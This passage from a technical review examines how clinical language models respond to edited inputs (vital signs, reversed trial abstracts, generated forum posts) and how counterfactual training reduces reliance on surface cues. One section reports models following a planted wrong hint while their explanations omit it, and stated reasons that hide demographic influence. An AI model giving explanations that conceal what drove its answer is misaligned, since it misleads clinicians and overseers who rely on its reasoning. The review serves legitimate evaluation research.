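| Phi-4 14B | 0.9 | 32.4 | 73.1 | 90.1 |
| Meditron3-Phi4 14B (medical) | 0.6 | 26.6 | 69.8 | 90.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 70B | 1.8 | 25.0 | 72.4 | 90.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 15.0 | 29.5 | 69.5 | 88.3 |
| OpenBioLLM 70B (medical) | 4.0 | 10.4 | 54.8 | 82.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 1.4 | 16.3 | 69.7 | 89.7 |
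| GPT-OSS 120B | 4.1 | 1.6 | 64.6 | 82.4 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 7.1 | 33.3 | 62.9 | 88.3 |
| Average | 4.4 | 21.9 | 67.1 | 87.9 |

The flip rates are hard to interpret because a single vital sign should not usually decide whether a model predicts death. The direction scores are more informative. The models' predictions moved the right way in almost nine out of ten edits with the template, but in only two out of three with the full note. Predictions of length of stay showed a similar gap, with 81.0% for the template and 65.2% for the full note. The monotonicity scores hardly differed between the formats (90.6% and 92.2% for mortality) because small errors in opposite directions cancel out in an average.

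*DeVisE* suggests that the other information in a full note dilutes the vital sign, so models may give important changes too little weight. But giving a vital sign less weight there isn't necessarily a fault. One of the published notes describes a patient with stage IV lung cancer and a history of heart attack and stroke. A heart rate of 120 adds less to what a doctor knows about her than it would if the doctor had only a list of vital signs.

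The rest of the note may also contradict the edit, for example if the history still describes the old heart rate. In the published example, the edit changes only the heart rate in the physical examination. The team's file comparison and manual checks ensure that the new number is in the right place, but they don't show whether another sentence still supports the old one. A model could reasonably give weight to such a sentence.

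Some models' predictions may also have had little room to change. Only 7% of the patients died, yet Phi-4 was right about only 28% of all patients from the full notes, so it must have wrongly predicted death for about two-thirds of them. If its estimated risk of death was already very high, a worse heart rate could hardly raise it. GPT-OSS had the opposite problem with the templates, where its scores are consistent with almost never predicting death. This may explain why it is the only model that flipped less often with templates than with full notes.

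Two further experiments could separate the effects of dilution and contradiction. A tester could add unrelated but consistent medical history to the templates, to dilute the vital sign without contradicting it. The tester could also repeat the comparison on full notes that mention the edited vital sign only once. *DeVisE* does neither, so the 21-point gap shows that the surrounding text matters but doesn't establish how much dilution and contradiction each contribute.

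### Doubtful directions and demographic edits

The expected directions are debatable for blood pressure, which accounts for 44% of the vital-sign edits. The severity grades count high and low readings as equally serious, though the team acknowledges that their effects may differ. A systolic pressure of 120 to 139 counts as "high". The average patient's was 129, so lowering it to 95 counts as an improvement. But low blood pressure can be a sign of shock in intensive care, so a model's prediction could reasonably move in the opposite direction.

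Some edited readings are also impossible. The "very low" band for systolic pressure runs from 1 to 70, while the average diastolic pressure was 71. Since each edit changes only one value, many patients given a value in this band must have a systolic pressure below their diastolic pressure. These faults make it unclear what score a perfect model would get, but they don't explain the gap between the two formats, because they affect both.

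*DeVisE* has no paraphrase baseline, so its flip rates may include reactions to wording alone. This matters less for the direction scores, because such reactions would push predictions up about as often as down, and 87.9% is far above 50%. Models also assigned the edited notes lower probability as text the further the severity moved, even towards normal, so part of their reaction may be to an unexpected number. Llama 3.3 70B reacted strongly even to edits that left the severity grade unchanged.

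The missing baseline matters most for the demographic edits. All the models predicted longer stays when the patient was made older, which is medically plausible. Changing gender or ethnicity had smaller effects on average but flipped up to 23% of predictions. Where the differences were significant, most models predicted longer stays for Black patients and shorter ones for women and for white, Asian and Pacific patients. *DeVisE* links this pattern to known disparities in healthcare. A consistent direction across models is better evidence of bias than a flip rate, but the words themselves could still contribute, as Kohankhaki and colleagues suspected of "White" in their templates. The comparison also needs a stated expected answer, which *DeVisE* doesn't give for gender or ethnicity.

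### Structured readings with a neutral control

Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment*, found much higher direction scores with structured data. They gave Qwen3-8B, a small model, a series of measurements from MIMIC patients and asked for each patient's risk of needing a ventilator within 24 hours. They then made the latest respiratory evidence worse or better, by three different amounts, and kept everything else the same.

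Worse evidence raised the predicted risk in 97.3% to 99.9% of cases, and better evidence lowered it in 86.8% to 91.9%. The strongest changes moved the estimate up by 45 percentage points or down by 26. Part of that difference arises because an estimate of 20%, for example, can rise by 80 points but fall by only 20. When the researchers divided each change by the largest change possible in that direction, moderate and strong evidence still had a larger effect when it pointed to higher risk.

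They also included a control that *DeVisE* lacks. Adding neutral evidence did not change the estimates, and repeating known evidence moved them by an average of 0.7 points. This rules out that the model was reacting to any addition, though it doesn't test rewording.

Yet the model forecast poorly, scoring 0.545 at ranking patients by risk, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. *DeVisE* reports a similar result for length of stay. The models using templates changed their predictions in the right direction 81% of the time but chose the correct one of four equally common categories only 26% of the time. Evidently, models can learn that a lower oxygen level is bad much more easily than they can learn how much it matters for a particular patient.

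### Trial abstracts with the outcome reversed

Models did far better when the edited text stated the answer outright. In *Evidence Use and Identifier-Conditioned Prior Knowledge in Large Language Model Classification*, Windisch, Koechli and colleagues (2026) used 250 abstracts of randomised cancer trials from seven major journals. Models had to decide whether each trial had met its primary endpoint, the main outcome its investigators had set in advance. The researchers reversed that result in each abstract and changed as little else as possible. This meant editing the results and conclusions every time, but the title in only 13 abstracts and the methods in four.

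These trials were published between 2005 and 2023, so a model may have learned their real results in training. To test how well the models could answer without the abstract, the researchers also gave each one only the title, or only the article's DOI (digital object identifier), a permanent code that does not contain the result. In the last condition, they combined the reversed abstract with the original DOI, so that a model would give a different answer depending on whether it followed the text or recalled the real trial. The table shows accuracy, which is measured against the reversed labels in the last two rows.

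| Input | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original title and abstract | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Title only | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.79 |
| DOI only | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Reversed abstract | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Reversed abstract with original DOI | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.95 |

All three models followed the reversed text almost every time. Adding the DOI lowered accuracy by at most one percentage point, or two to three trials. Windisch and colleagues interpret this as a small effect of the identifier, but they ran each input once at the companies' default settings, and random variation could produce a difference this small. The abstract alone was already a fairly strong test, since the drugs, the disease and the number of patients are often enough to identify a trial.

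The DOI helped all three models, although their DOI-only scores look barely better than the 58.4% they would get by always answering "positive", and the 95% intervals for Gemini and Claude extend down to 57%. Always answering "positive" would get every negative trial wrong, but the models recognised trials of both kinds. GPT-5.2 identified 76% of the positive trials and 55% of the negative ones, which add up to 131%. The sums for Gemini and Claude were 130% and 126%. A model that ignored the DOI would have a sum of about 100%, with a standard error of about 6 points.

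This doesn't prove that the models had memorized the trials, because a DOI can reveal the journal and sometimes the year, and some journals publish more positive results than others. The researchers suggest swapping DOIs between trials, or inventing DOIs with the same journal and year, to distinguish memorization from inferences based on the journal or year.

The reversed abstracts may also have been easier than real ones. GPT-5.2 scored 0.99 on them and 0.96 on the originals, and Gemini also did slightly better on the reversed ones. Some original abstracts don't state clearly whether the trial met its primary endpoint, so the annotators had to consult the full paper. An editor who reverses the result, however, has to make it explicit. Kaushik and colleagues' revised film reviews had a similar advantage.

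### When following the text is a mistake

Following the text was correct for the reversed abstracts because the task was to classify the result as reported. But a doctor asking whether a treatment works also needs the model to flag an absurd report. In *Faithfulness vs. Safety* (2026), Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues replaced the treatment in real trial reports with an invented word, an unrelated drug, an everyday object such as a SIM card, or a toxic substance such as mustard gas. They then asked nine models what the trials showed and allowed "uncertain" as an answer.

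The models mostly answered as if the trials were genuine. Even when the prompt encouraged scepticism, no model's use of "uncertain" rose by more than 13 percentage points on average compared with the real treatments. If the question is only what the studies report, the answers are defensible, although a warning would clearly be better. Mo and colleagues don't claim to know when a model should question the text it is given, but their results show that near-perfect scores on reversed abstracts could come from models that accept whatever they read.

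Following a document can also lead a model to replace a correct answer with a wrong one. Zhang, Bornet and colleagues (2025) tested this in *HealthContradict* with yes-or-no questions about treatments, each paired with a correct and an incorrect web page. GPT-4o answered 77.5% of the questions correctly without a page, 97.5% with the correct page and 64.5% with the incorrect one. The prompt told the models to answer from the supplied page, so some of the errors with the incorrect page came from following instructions.

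Llama-3.1-8B often had the opposite problem. Of the questions it got wrong from memory, it still got 66.5% wrong after seeing the correct page. *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning* (2025) calls these two faults *context-ignoring* and *context-overfitting*, and reports that both persisted across prompts and after extra training.

A model's earlier answer can also influence its new one, even when the evidence is unchanged. In another experiment, Zeng and Zhang kept a patient's current measurements the same and changed only the earlier risk estimate shown to the model. Raising it from 10% to 90% raised the new estimate by 26 percentage points. The researchers had simply chosen the earlier number, whereas a real earlier estimate might deserve some weight if it reflected information that is no longer available. Warning the model in the prompt that the earlier estimate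 might be wrong reduced the effect only slightly and made the predictions a little less accurate.

### Why some models pass and others fail

The scores in these studies measure different things and can't be compared directly, but they differ in a way that suggests an explanation.

| Study | What the edit changed | What the model had to do | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windisch and colleagues | The reported outcome of a trial | Recognise a stated result | 96–99% correct |
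| Zeng and Zhang | Respiratory measurements | Adjust a risk estimate from structured data | 87–99.9% in the right direction |
| *DeVisE*, templates | One vital sign | Adjust a risk estimate from a short list | 88% in the right direction |
| *DeVisE*, raw notes | One vital sign | Adjust a risk estimate from a full note | 67% in the right direction |
| Chen and colleagues | The clues that separate two diagnoses | Weigh conflicting clues | 16–30% of trap cases correct for single models, given a correct control |

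Models responded best when the text stated the answer or presented the changed fact with little else around it. They did worst when they had to infer the answer from conflicting clues. The *DeVisE* comparison is the clearest evidence for this because the same models received the same edits in both formats.

Differences between models are a less convincing explanation. GPT-5 got 29% of the trap cases right when it had diagnosed the control correctly, while the closely related GPT-5.2 classified 99% of the reversed abstracts correctly. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 show a similar contrast. Qwen3-8B, a far smaller model, almost always reacted in the right direction to worse respiratory measurements. The choice of model does matter within a single test, where direction scores on the raw notes ranged over 18 points. The studies in the table tested no model newer than December 2025, so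 the low scores may not apply to current models.

The expected answers also become less reliable as the tasks get harder. A reversed trial result has one correct label, but some of the expected directions in *DeVisE* are doubtful, and some trap cases allow two diagnoses. Turk's surgery edits show how flawed test cases can mislead, since many of the apparent failures came from incoherent records. Harder inference and worse answer keys would both lower the scores, and these studies can't separate their effects.

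The trial abstracts could be used to test whether harder inference lowers scores, because their correct labels would stay the same if the task became harder. A tester could first remove every sentence that states whether the trial met its endpoint, leaving only the figures for each group. The next version could add a favourable secondary result to the abstract of each failed trial. If the same models scored progressively worse on these versions, the harder inference would be the cause, since the answer key would be as reliable as before.

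## Whether a model's explanation reveals the cue

A model's explanation may not reveal the cue behind its answer. Most language models will explain an answer on request, and asking takes less work than building edited pairs, but the explanation can be ambiguous. Suppose a model labels the beer drinker's drug use as "current" and explains that "the social history documents ongoing substance use". This could mean that the model counted beer as a drug, missed the denial, or discounted the denial because of the beer. Step-by-step reasoning reduced false reports of drug use in Sakib and colleagues' study, but reasoning can improve an answer without accurately describing what produced it.

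A tester can use an edited pair of notes to check a model's explanation. The tester asks for an answer and an explanation, changes one factor in the note, and records whether the answer changes and whether the explanation mentions that factor. If removing the mention of beer changes the answer from "current" to "none" and the explanation never mentioned alcohol, it left out something that affected the answer. Researchers call an explanation *faithful* if it reflects what led to the answer, and *plausible* if it sounds convincing.

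### Explanations that leave out what changed the answer

In *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) ran this check on four sets of medical questions. They changed the patient's age or sex, negated a finding, or reversed a word such as "mild", then looked for the new detail in the model's written reasoning. The table shows the results for eleven open-weight models as percentages of the edited questions. Three of the four figures are published rates or were calculated from them by subtraction, and the fourth is the remainder.

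| | Answer stayed | Answer changed |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning mentions the new detail | 7.6 | 2.9 |
| Reasoning does not mention it | 72.9 | 16.6 |

The right-hand column is more useful to a tester than the 72.9% that Xu and colleagues emphasise. Two clinicians reviewed 197 edited questions and found the original answer still defensible in 98.5% of them, so keeping the answer was usually fine, and the reasoning may not have needed to mention a detail that made no difference. When an edit did change the answer, the reasoning mentioned the new detail only about 15% of the time (2.9 out of 19.5). Some of those answers may have changed because of the wording alone. The models were also small, with at most 14 billion parameters, and two of them wrote only about 21 words of reasoning.

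In another test, the team deleted or altered steps in the written reasoning and had each model continue from the edited version. Across 14 models, the median change in accuracy was about zero. Each model still had the question, so it could work out the answer again. Xu and colleagues call such reasoning "decorative", meaning it doesn't drive the answer. They distinguish it from unfaithful reasoning, which also misdescribes what drives the answer.

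*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) tested three larger closed models on 100 MedQA questions. Its clearest result comes from adding a line that pointed to a wrong option, such as "Hint: the correct answer is B". The figures are percentages.

| Model | Accuracy without hint | Accuracy with wrong hint | Chose the hinted option | Explanation acknowledged the hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
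| GPT-5 | 91 | 26 | 74 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 89 | 20 | 80 | 51 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87 | 13 | 85 | 0 |

Even Claude's acknowledgements are of little use for predicting whether it chose the hinted option. It did so in 80% of the cases where it acknowledged the hint and in 80% of those where it didn't. When the hint was correct, no model acknowledged it.

As another cue, the researchers put three worked examples before each question, all with B as the correct answer. The models wrongly chose B in only 1% to 2% of questions, and no explanation mentioned the position of the answer. GPT-5's explanations therefore did not mention this cue, which changed almost none of its answers, or the one that changed most of them.

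Zaman and Srivastava (2025) reasonably argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that an explanation that omits a hint may be incomplete rather than unfaithful, since any short account of a large computation must leave something out. In their experiments on multi-step reasoning, allowing models to generate more text raised the rate at which they mentioned the hint to as much as 90% in some settings. Afolabi and colleagues asked for only two to four sentences and counted acknowledgements with a list of set phrases, which could miss subtler ones. But even if an explanation is only incomplete, a tester won't find the omitted cue in it.

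An explicit hint is also an unusual cue, since a model might take it as an instruction. *Whose doctor does the AI recommend?* (2026) examined more ordinary cues in an audit of models that recommend physicians. It compared 21,143 stated reasons with the measured influence of each feature. The physician's gender and ethnicity accounted for 3.0% and 3.5% of the total influence, but each appeared in at most 0.03% of the reasons. Physicians' ratings appeared in 57% to 91% of the reasons, roughly in line with their influence. The reasons were a fair guide to the features that patients would expect a model to use, but they rarely revealed the influence of other features.

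### Whether the cited evidence mattered

The reverse check removes text that the explanation does cite. Afolabi and colleagues asked each model for up to five reasoning steps, each with an exact quotation from the question. They then replaced one quoted passage at a time in the question with a redaction marker and asked again. This removes evidence from the question and leaves the written reasoning unchanged, although they describe it as removing a reasoning step.

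They report four measures. *Causal density* is the average share of steps whose removal changed the answer. The *damage rate* is the share of removals that made the answer wrong, among questions the model first got right. The *rescue rate* is the share of removals that made the answer right, among questions the model first got wrong. *Causal net flip* is the damage rate minus the rescue rate. The table gives the main results in per cent.

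| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Causal density | Damage | Rescue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 92 | 90 | 10 | 5 | 31 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 86 | 78 | 12 | 11 | 14 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 89 | 84 | 11 | 9 | 22 |

Because rescue exceeds damage in every row, the paper concludes that removals helped more often than they harmed. That is a mistake, because the two rates have different denominators. GPT-5 got 92 questions right and 8 wrong. Five per cent of 92 is about 4.6 questions, and 31% of 8 is about 2.5, so harm was nearly twice as common as help. For Gemini it was about three times as common, and for Claude nearly five times. (The paper's text puts Claude's loss of accuracy at one point, but the damage and rescue rates fit the eight points in its results table.)

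The low causal density is real but hard to interpret. In the published example, a baby has recurrent bacterial infections, silver hair, and large vacuoles in his white blood cells, which together suggest a rare immune disorder called Chediak–Higashi syndrome. Redacting "recurrent bacterial infections" leaves the next sentence intact, and that sentence mentions his hospital stays for bacterial infections. Even with both mentions removed, a good doctor could reach the same diagnosis from the hair and the vacuoles. When several findings support an answer, removing any one of them may change nothing, even if the model used them all. The researchers acknowledge that single removals can't detect such combinations.

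In *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, Bolla, Deb Purkayastha and Nandi (2026) removed concepts the models cited from 150 MedQA questions and report that only 23.3% were "causally necessary" across six models. Even that figure may be too high, because paraphrasing the questions also changed about 22.5% of answers on average, and in three of the models it changed at least as many answers as removing a concept did. The paraphrases were full rewrites, so they are not a matched baseline, but the comparison leaves it unclear how many of the concepts mattered.

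Bolla and colleagues found that removing a cited concept changed 40% of wrong answers but only 21% of correct ones, and they take this as a sign that correct answers often come from shortcuts. A simpler explanation is that models tend to be less certain when they are wrong, so any edit is more likely to change a wrong answer. This could also explain GPT-5's high rescue rate.

### Comparing effects with mentions

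Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, avoid relying on single answers by collecting 50 responses to each version of a question. For each concept C in a question, such as the patient's vital signs, they calculate two quantities:

CE(C) = average over edits of KL(answers after the edit ‖ original answers)

EE(C) = share of explanations that present C as an influence on the answer.

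CE is the *causal concept effect* and EE is the *explanation-implied effect*. A question's faithfulness score is the correlation between CE and EE across the concepts in the question. The score is 1 if the explanations mention concepts in proportion to their effects, and negative if they tend to mention the less influential concepts.

For the medical test, GPT-4o removed concepts from 30 MedQA questions about patients. The researchers chose removal because the right response to a changed clinical value can be hard to judge. They also pooled information across questions because 50 responses give a noisy estimate for any one edit. GPT-3.5 scored 0.50, GPT-4o 0.34 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.30. The 90% intervals are wide (0.18 to 0.77 for GPT-3.5 and 0.01 to 0.59 for Claude), so the order of the models is uncertain.

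One question concerned the long-term care of a 19-year-old woman who had collapsed at cheerleading practice and was refusing hospital meals. The fact that she was alert and oriented on arrival had the largest effect on Claude's answers (0.32), but none of its explanations mentioned it. All of them mentioned her vital signs (0.07), and 96% mentioned her refusal of treatment (0.10). A clinician reading those explanations would have been misled about which fact most affected Claude's answers.

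The score is less informative when nothing in a question has much effect on the model's answer. On the same question, the published effects for GPT-4o ranged only from 0.02 to 0.04. A correlation doesn't depend on the overall size of the effects, so trivial differences can produce a low score. Matton and colleagues also note that their method sometimes fails when concepts are correlated.

### Texts generated from a causal model

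In all these studies, the edited question is a best guess at how the text would have read if one fact had been different. *LIBERTy* (Toker, Calderon and colleagues, 2026) avoids this guess by generating both texts from an explicit causal model. One of its three datasets consists of invented posts to a medical forum, and the task is to decide whether the writer has migraine, sinusitis or influenza.

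The program first picks one of the three diseases at random. The disease then influences seven symptoms, each of which is absent (0), mild (1) or strong (2). Two symptoms also influence a third, as in the rule for headache:

headache = 0.7 × migraine + 0.4 × sinusitis + 0.3 × light sensitivity + 0.3 × nasal congestion + noise,

where "migraine" and "sinusitis" are 1 if the patient has that disease and 0 otherwise. The program rounds the result to 0, 1 or 2. GPT-4o turns the symptoms into a post, using a narrative template based on a real Reddit post and an invented persona with a job, a hobby and a family.

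The program creates the counterfactual by changing one symptom and recalculating whatever depends on it, while keeping the disease, noise, template and persona the same. For example, a migraine patient might have strong light sensitivity, no congestion and a noise value of 0.3. The headache score is 0.7 + 0.6 + 0.3 = 1.6, which rounds to strong. Without light sensitivity, the score is 1.0, so the headache becomes mild. GPT-4o then writes the new post at temperature zero, so that random word choices don't add other differences.

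The effect of the change on a model f is

f(counterfactual post) − f(original post),

a list of the changes in probability for the three diseases. If migraine falls from 0.7 to 0.4 while sinusitis rises from 0.2 to 0.4 and influenza from 0.1 to 0.2, the effect is (−0.3, +0.2, +0.1). Adding the sizes of these changes gives a sensitivity of 0.6, on a scale from 0 to 2.

The next table shows average sensitivity to each symptom. The researchers trained the first three models on generated posts, while Llama and GPT-4o received only instructions.

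| Symptom | DeBERTa | T5 | Qwen2.5 1.5B | Llama 3.1 8B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light sensitivity | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.52 | 0.88 |
| Facial pain | 0.59 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.44 | 0.64 |
| Nasal congestion | 0.40 | 0.51 | 0.44 | 0.59 | 0.68 |
| Dizziness | 0.51 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.36 |
| Headache | 0.40 | 0.53 | 0.43 | 0.36 | 0.37 |
| Fever | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.47 | 0.50 |
| Weakness | 0.42 | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.33 | 0.22 |

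The trained models reacted least to fever, which makes sense because both influenza and sinusitis cause it in the generated data. GPT-4o reacted least to weakness, although only influenza makes weakness more likely in that data. Toker and colleagues give no correct sensitivities for this dataset, since changing a symptom doesn't change the disease that caused it. But a tester could use the equations to calculate how much each symptom should change the probability of each disease, and compare the models' reactions with those values.

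### How well explanation methods recovered the effects

Toker and colleagues used these known effects to grade eight explanation methods. These methods calculate estimates of how much a concept influences a model, so the results don't directly apply to explanations a model writes about itself. One family of methods searches for a similar existing post with the desired symptom value. Another has a language model edit the original post, and a third erases the symptom from the model's internal representation.

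The best method found similar posts using a DeBERTa model trained to predict the disease. For individual patients, it correctly identified which of two symptom changes had the larger effect in 75% of comparisons. Part of its advantage came from its similarity to one of the models it was explaining. Its error (0 is perfect) was 0.18 for the DeBERTa classifier but 0.46 for GPT-4o, about the same as the 0.47 for a method that matched posts by predicted symptoms.

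Editing by a language model was the least accurate method, with 36% of comparisons right. Toker and colleagues suggest that the edits by Gemini 1.5 Pro reflected its built-in assumptions about what should change instead of the process that generated the posts. The reference texts may also be partly responsible for the low score. In one published pair, the only intended difference is that the writer no longer feels slightly weak, but GPT-4o also reworded several sentences about birdwatching and added one about teaching patients coping skills. The "true" effect of weakness therefore includes the effect of these other changes on the model, which a careful edit of one sentence would rightly leave out.

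Generated texts have advantages over edited notes because the tester knows every fact that went into them, linked symptoms change together according to a stated rule, and no patient data are involved. Human annotators checked the disease posts and found that they contained all the intended symptom values. However, the posts lack the shorthand, copied passages and contradictions of hospital notes, and the researchers simplified the links between symptoms.

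The disease dataset tests only symptoms, which a model is supposed to use. The same program could test a surface cue if its designer made the writer's occupation depend on the disease in the training posts, then changed only the occupation in the test posts. The designer would know exactly how strongly the cue predicted each disease, which nobody knows for alcohol and drug use in real notes.

### Using explanations alongside edits

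An explanation can't replace an edit test, because leaving out a cue is no evidence that the model ignored it. Claude's explanations about the vital signs showed that mentioning a cue doesn't prove reliance on it either. A mention is still useful for choosing which cue to test. If a model writes that a patient's drinking makes drug use likely, the tester can remove the drinking from the note and see whether the answer changes.

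Careful reading by experts doesn't solve the problem. Afolabi and colleagues had five physicians rate the three closed models' replies to 30 patients' posts. The models' average ratings for logical consistency were almost identical, from 4.02 to 4.10 out of 5, while those for medical accuracy ranged from 3.49 to 4.03. These ratings suggest that a reply can be coherent without being correct. They also involved no edits, so they can't show whether the stated reasons were the real ones.

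Explanations are also worth testing separately from answers, because clinicians read them. *Beyond Accuracy* notes that a model given a patient's demographic details may add assumptions about lifestyle or whether the patient will follow treatment, even when its final answer stays the same. A flip rate would miss these assumptions. A tester could find them by comparing the explanations for the two texts in a pair, provided the tester also compares both with the explanation for a paraphrase.

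## Training on edited notes

If a model relies on a surface cue, developers can add edited copies of notes to its training data. Ordinary labelled notes help little because they contain the same link between cue and label that led the model to rely on the cue. In the drug-status study, fine-tuning on ordinary labelled notes left a 20-point gap between drinkers and non-drinkers.

Suppose a training set has 100 notes on drinkers and 100 on non-drinkers. The table shows how many are labeled "current" for drug use before and after the developer adds one edited copy of every note.

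| Training notes | "Current" among drinkers | "Current" among non-drinkers |
|---|---|---|
| Originals only | 80 of 100 | 10 of 100 |
| With answer-preserving copies (drinking changed) | 90 of 200 | 90 of 200 |
| With answer-changing copies (drug statement changed) | 100 of 200 | 100 of 200 |

Either kind of edit makes drinking useless for predicting the label. An answer-preserving edit does this only for the cue the editor changes, while an answer-changing edit does it for everything the editor leaves alone, including cues nobody has thought of. Answer-changing edits had this effect on "horror" in the film reviews, and Román Jaimes used the same effect against misleading phrases in sentence pairs. The drawback is that the editor may also leave alone evidence the model ought to use, and the edit then makes that evidence useless too.

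### Testing whether reliance has fallen

Comparing flip rates before and after training, on edited pairs from new patients, can mislead if the same editor wrote the training and test edits, because the model may have learned to recognise the editor. Most patients in a real dataset don't use drugs, so most edits that change the answer turn "none" into "current", and the editor's style becomes a cue for "current". This is a realistic worry, since a BERT classifier could tell the revised film reviews from the originals 77% of the time.

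A better test therefore holds several things back:

- **A cue.** If training changed only the drinking, the tester also removes smoking. A model that has learned to use the drug statement should ignore both.
- **A kind of edit.** If a language model wrote the training copies, clinicians write the test edits, and some of these should change a part of the note that the training edits never touched.
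- **A hospital.** Notes from elsewhere show whether the training helped where the cue and the label have a different relationship. The developer shouldn't use that hospital to choose the model's settings.

The tester also needs answer-changing pairs, since training could have taught the model to answer "none" to everything. The tester should train a second model on the same number of unedited notes, because an improvement may otherwise come from having more data.

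### Caregiver style in discharge summaries

*Data Augmentations for Improved (Large) Language Model Generalization* (Feder, Wald and colleagues, 2023) provides the most developed clinical example, in which the cue is the caregiver's writing style. Hospitals send patients with certain conditions to certain caregivers, so a classifier can partly predict the condition from the style of the note. At another hospital, the same style may be associated with different conditions.

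Their causal graph looks like this:

```
condition → clinical content → note ← caregiver
condition ↔ caregiver   (this link can change)
```

The clinical content is what the note conveys about the condition, apart from the caregiver's style. If a classifier used only this content, its predictions would not depend on who wrote the note.

To train such a classifier, Feder and colleagues imagine that every caregiver had written a version of every patient's note. With N patients and K caregivers, they minimise the *augmented risk*,

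R(h) = (1 / NK) Σᵢ Σ_c ℓ(h(x̂ᵢ(c)), yᵢ),

where x̂ᵢ(c) is an estimate of patient i's note as caregiver c would have written it, yᵢ is the patient's condition, h is the classifier and ℓ is the penalty for a poor prediction. When c is the person who really wrote the note, they keep the original.

Suppose Dr A sees 90 patients with pneumonia and 10 without, and Dr B sees 10 with and 90 without. The rule "predict pneumonia if the note reads like Dr A's" is right for 180 of the 200 real notes. In the augmented set, each patient has one note in each style, so the rule is right for one of the two, or 50% overall, and learning it no longer helps a model predict pneumonia.

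Feder and colleagues prove that with perfect estimates and unlimited data, minimising this risk is equivalent to training on notes from a hospital where caregivers see patients regardless of condition. The best classifier for that hospital has the same error rate however patients are assigned to caregivers, and no other classifier has a lower worst-case error. The proof assumes that the clinical content can be recovered from the note and that only the assignment of patients to caregivers changes. A different hospital has different caregivers and usually different rates of disease, so the guarantee doesn't strictly cover it, and experiments are needed to show whether the method works there.

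### Estimating notes that nobody wrote

The hard part is estimating x̂ᵢ(c), the version of note i that caregiver c would have written. If one caregiver mostly sees patients with high blood pressure and always records the reading, a model that imitates this caregiver may insert false blood pressure values into other patients' notes, because it has learned the high readings as part of the caregiver's writing style.

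Feder and colleagues deal with this by using other data from the record, written M, such as medications, laboratory results and vital signs. They assume *strong ignorability*:

X(c) ⊥ C | M.

In words, among patients with the same M, which caregiver a patient got is unrelated to what caregiver c would have written about them. Caregivers' patients must also overlap enough to allow comparison. M includes the condition itself, so if Dr B never treats pneumonia, the data contain no example of how Dr B would write about it. Overlap is therefore lowest where style best predicts the diagnosis.

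One of the two methods is to find patients of caregiver c with similar M and give their notes to a language model as examples. The model then rewrites the original note in the style of those examples.

The other method, *difference-in-differences*, comes from economics and doesn't produce any text. It works on embeddings, the lists of numbers with which a language model represents a note. For patient i, the researchers look for a similar patient j who started with the same caregiver but whose discharge summary was written by c. The estimate is

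x̂ᵢ(c) = xᵢ,pre + (xⱼ − xⱼ,pre),

where "pre" marks an earlier progress note. Take a single number from the embedding. If it is 2.0 in patient i's progress note, and goes from 1.5 to 2.5 between patient j's progress note and discharge summary, the estimate for patient i is 3.0.

This assumes that the two patients' notes would have changed by the same amount under the same caregiver. But patient j's illness also developed between the two notes, so the difference includes that change as well as c's style. Matching on medications and laboratory results is meant to keep the two courses of illness similar, but it can only do so for what those data record.

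Rewriting a note also risks removing clinical information. One example in the paper is an invented discharge summary for a 58-year-old man with pneumonia and a history of hypertension. GPT-4's version in another doctor's style is shorter and omits the hypertension, the shortness of breath and the X-ray findings. This edit changes the correct answer for a classifier that has to list the patient's conditions.

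### Results at other hospitals

The main clinical results use difference-in-differences, with patients matched on medications and laboratory results. Feder and colleagues trained PubMED BERT, a small model pretrained on biomedical abstracts, on notes from MIMIC-III, an earlier MIMIC release. The first task was to find the conditions mentioned in a record. The test records came from a 2010 competition, and the paper lists their sources as Partners HealthCare, the University of Pittsburgh Medical Center and the Department of Veterans Affairs.

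On these records, the augmented training raised precision (the share of reported conditions that were correct) by more than 7 percentage points and recall (the share of true conditions found) by more than 8, averaged over five runs. It did not help on MIMIC itself, which is expected if it removed a cue that works there.

The researchers also tried *naive augmentation*, in which a language model writes more examples without matched patients. On the outside records, this did slightly better than training on the original notes alone, but worse than every method designed for robustness. The methods ranked similarly when the task was dividing notes into sections, which was tested on private data from elsewhere.

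A third task, finding personal details left in notes, has the most complete published results. The table shows F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, as percentages.

| Training | MIMIC-III | Outside notes |
|---|---|---|
| Original notes | 79.3 | 66.9 |
| Naive augmentation | 80.4 | 66.5 |
| Reweighting | 79.9 | 70.0 |
| Reweighting with an invariance penalty | 79.8 | 69.6 |
| Difference-in-differences | 79.7 | 71.9 |

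Here the method gained five points over training on the original notes, but only about two over reweighting, which is much simpler. Someone choosing a method by the MIMIC column would have picked naive augmentation instead.

These are good results for accuracy at other hospitals. They are less direct evidence about caregiver style, because the experiments didn't change a note's style and check whether the classifier's answer stayed the same. The augmented training may also have helped in some other way.

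The main test of the rewriting method used 1,755 restaurant reviews and a simple word-count classifier that predicted whether the rating was good or bad. The researchers selected reviews so that mentioning food had a correlation of 0.72 with the rating, which did not hold in the test data. Accuracy was 0.64 with the original reviews, 0.62 with naive augmentation, 0.68 with reweighting and 0.75 with GPT-4's matched rewrites. On the unmodified data, the rewrites lowered accuracy from 0.85 to 0.84.

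The comparison with naive augmentation isn't quite fair, because there were 2,537 matched rewrites and only 1,000 naive ones. The rewrites may also have changed things other than food, because the published GPT-4 prompt is for a review that would earn the comparison review's ratings and has no instruction about adding or leaving out food.

### Reweighting, and what happens when the edits are poor

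Reweighting creates no new notes. It gives more weight to real notes that go against the correlation. The weight of a note with condition y and caregiver c is

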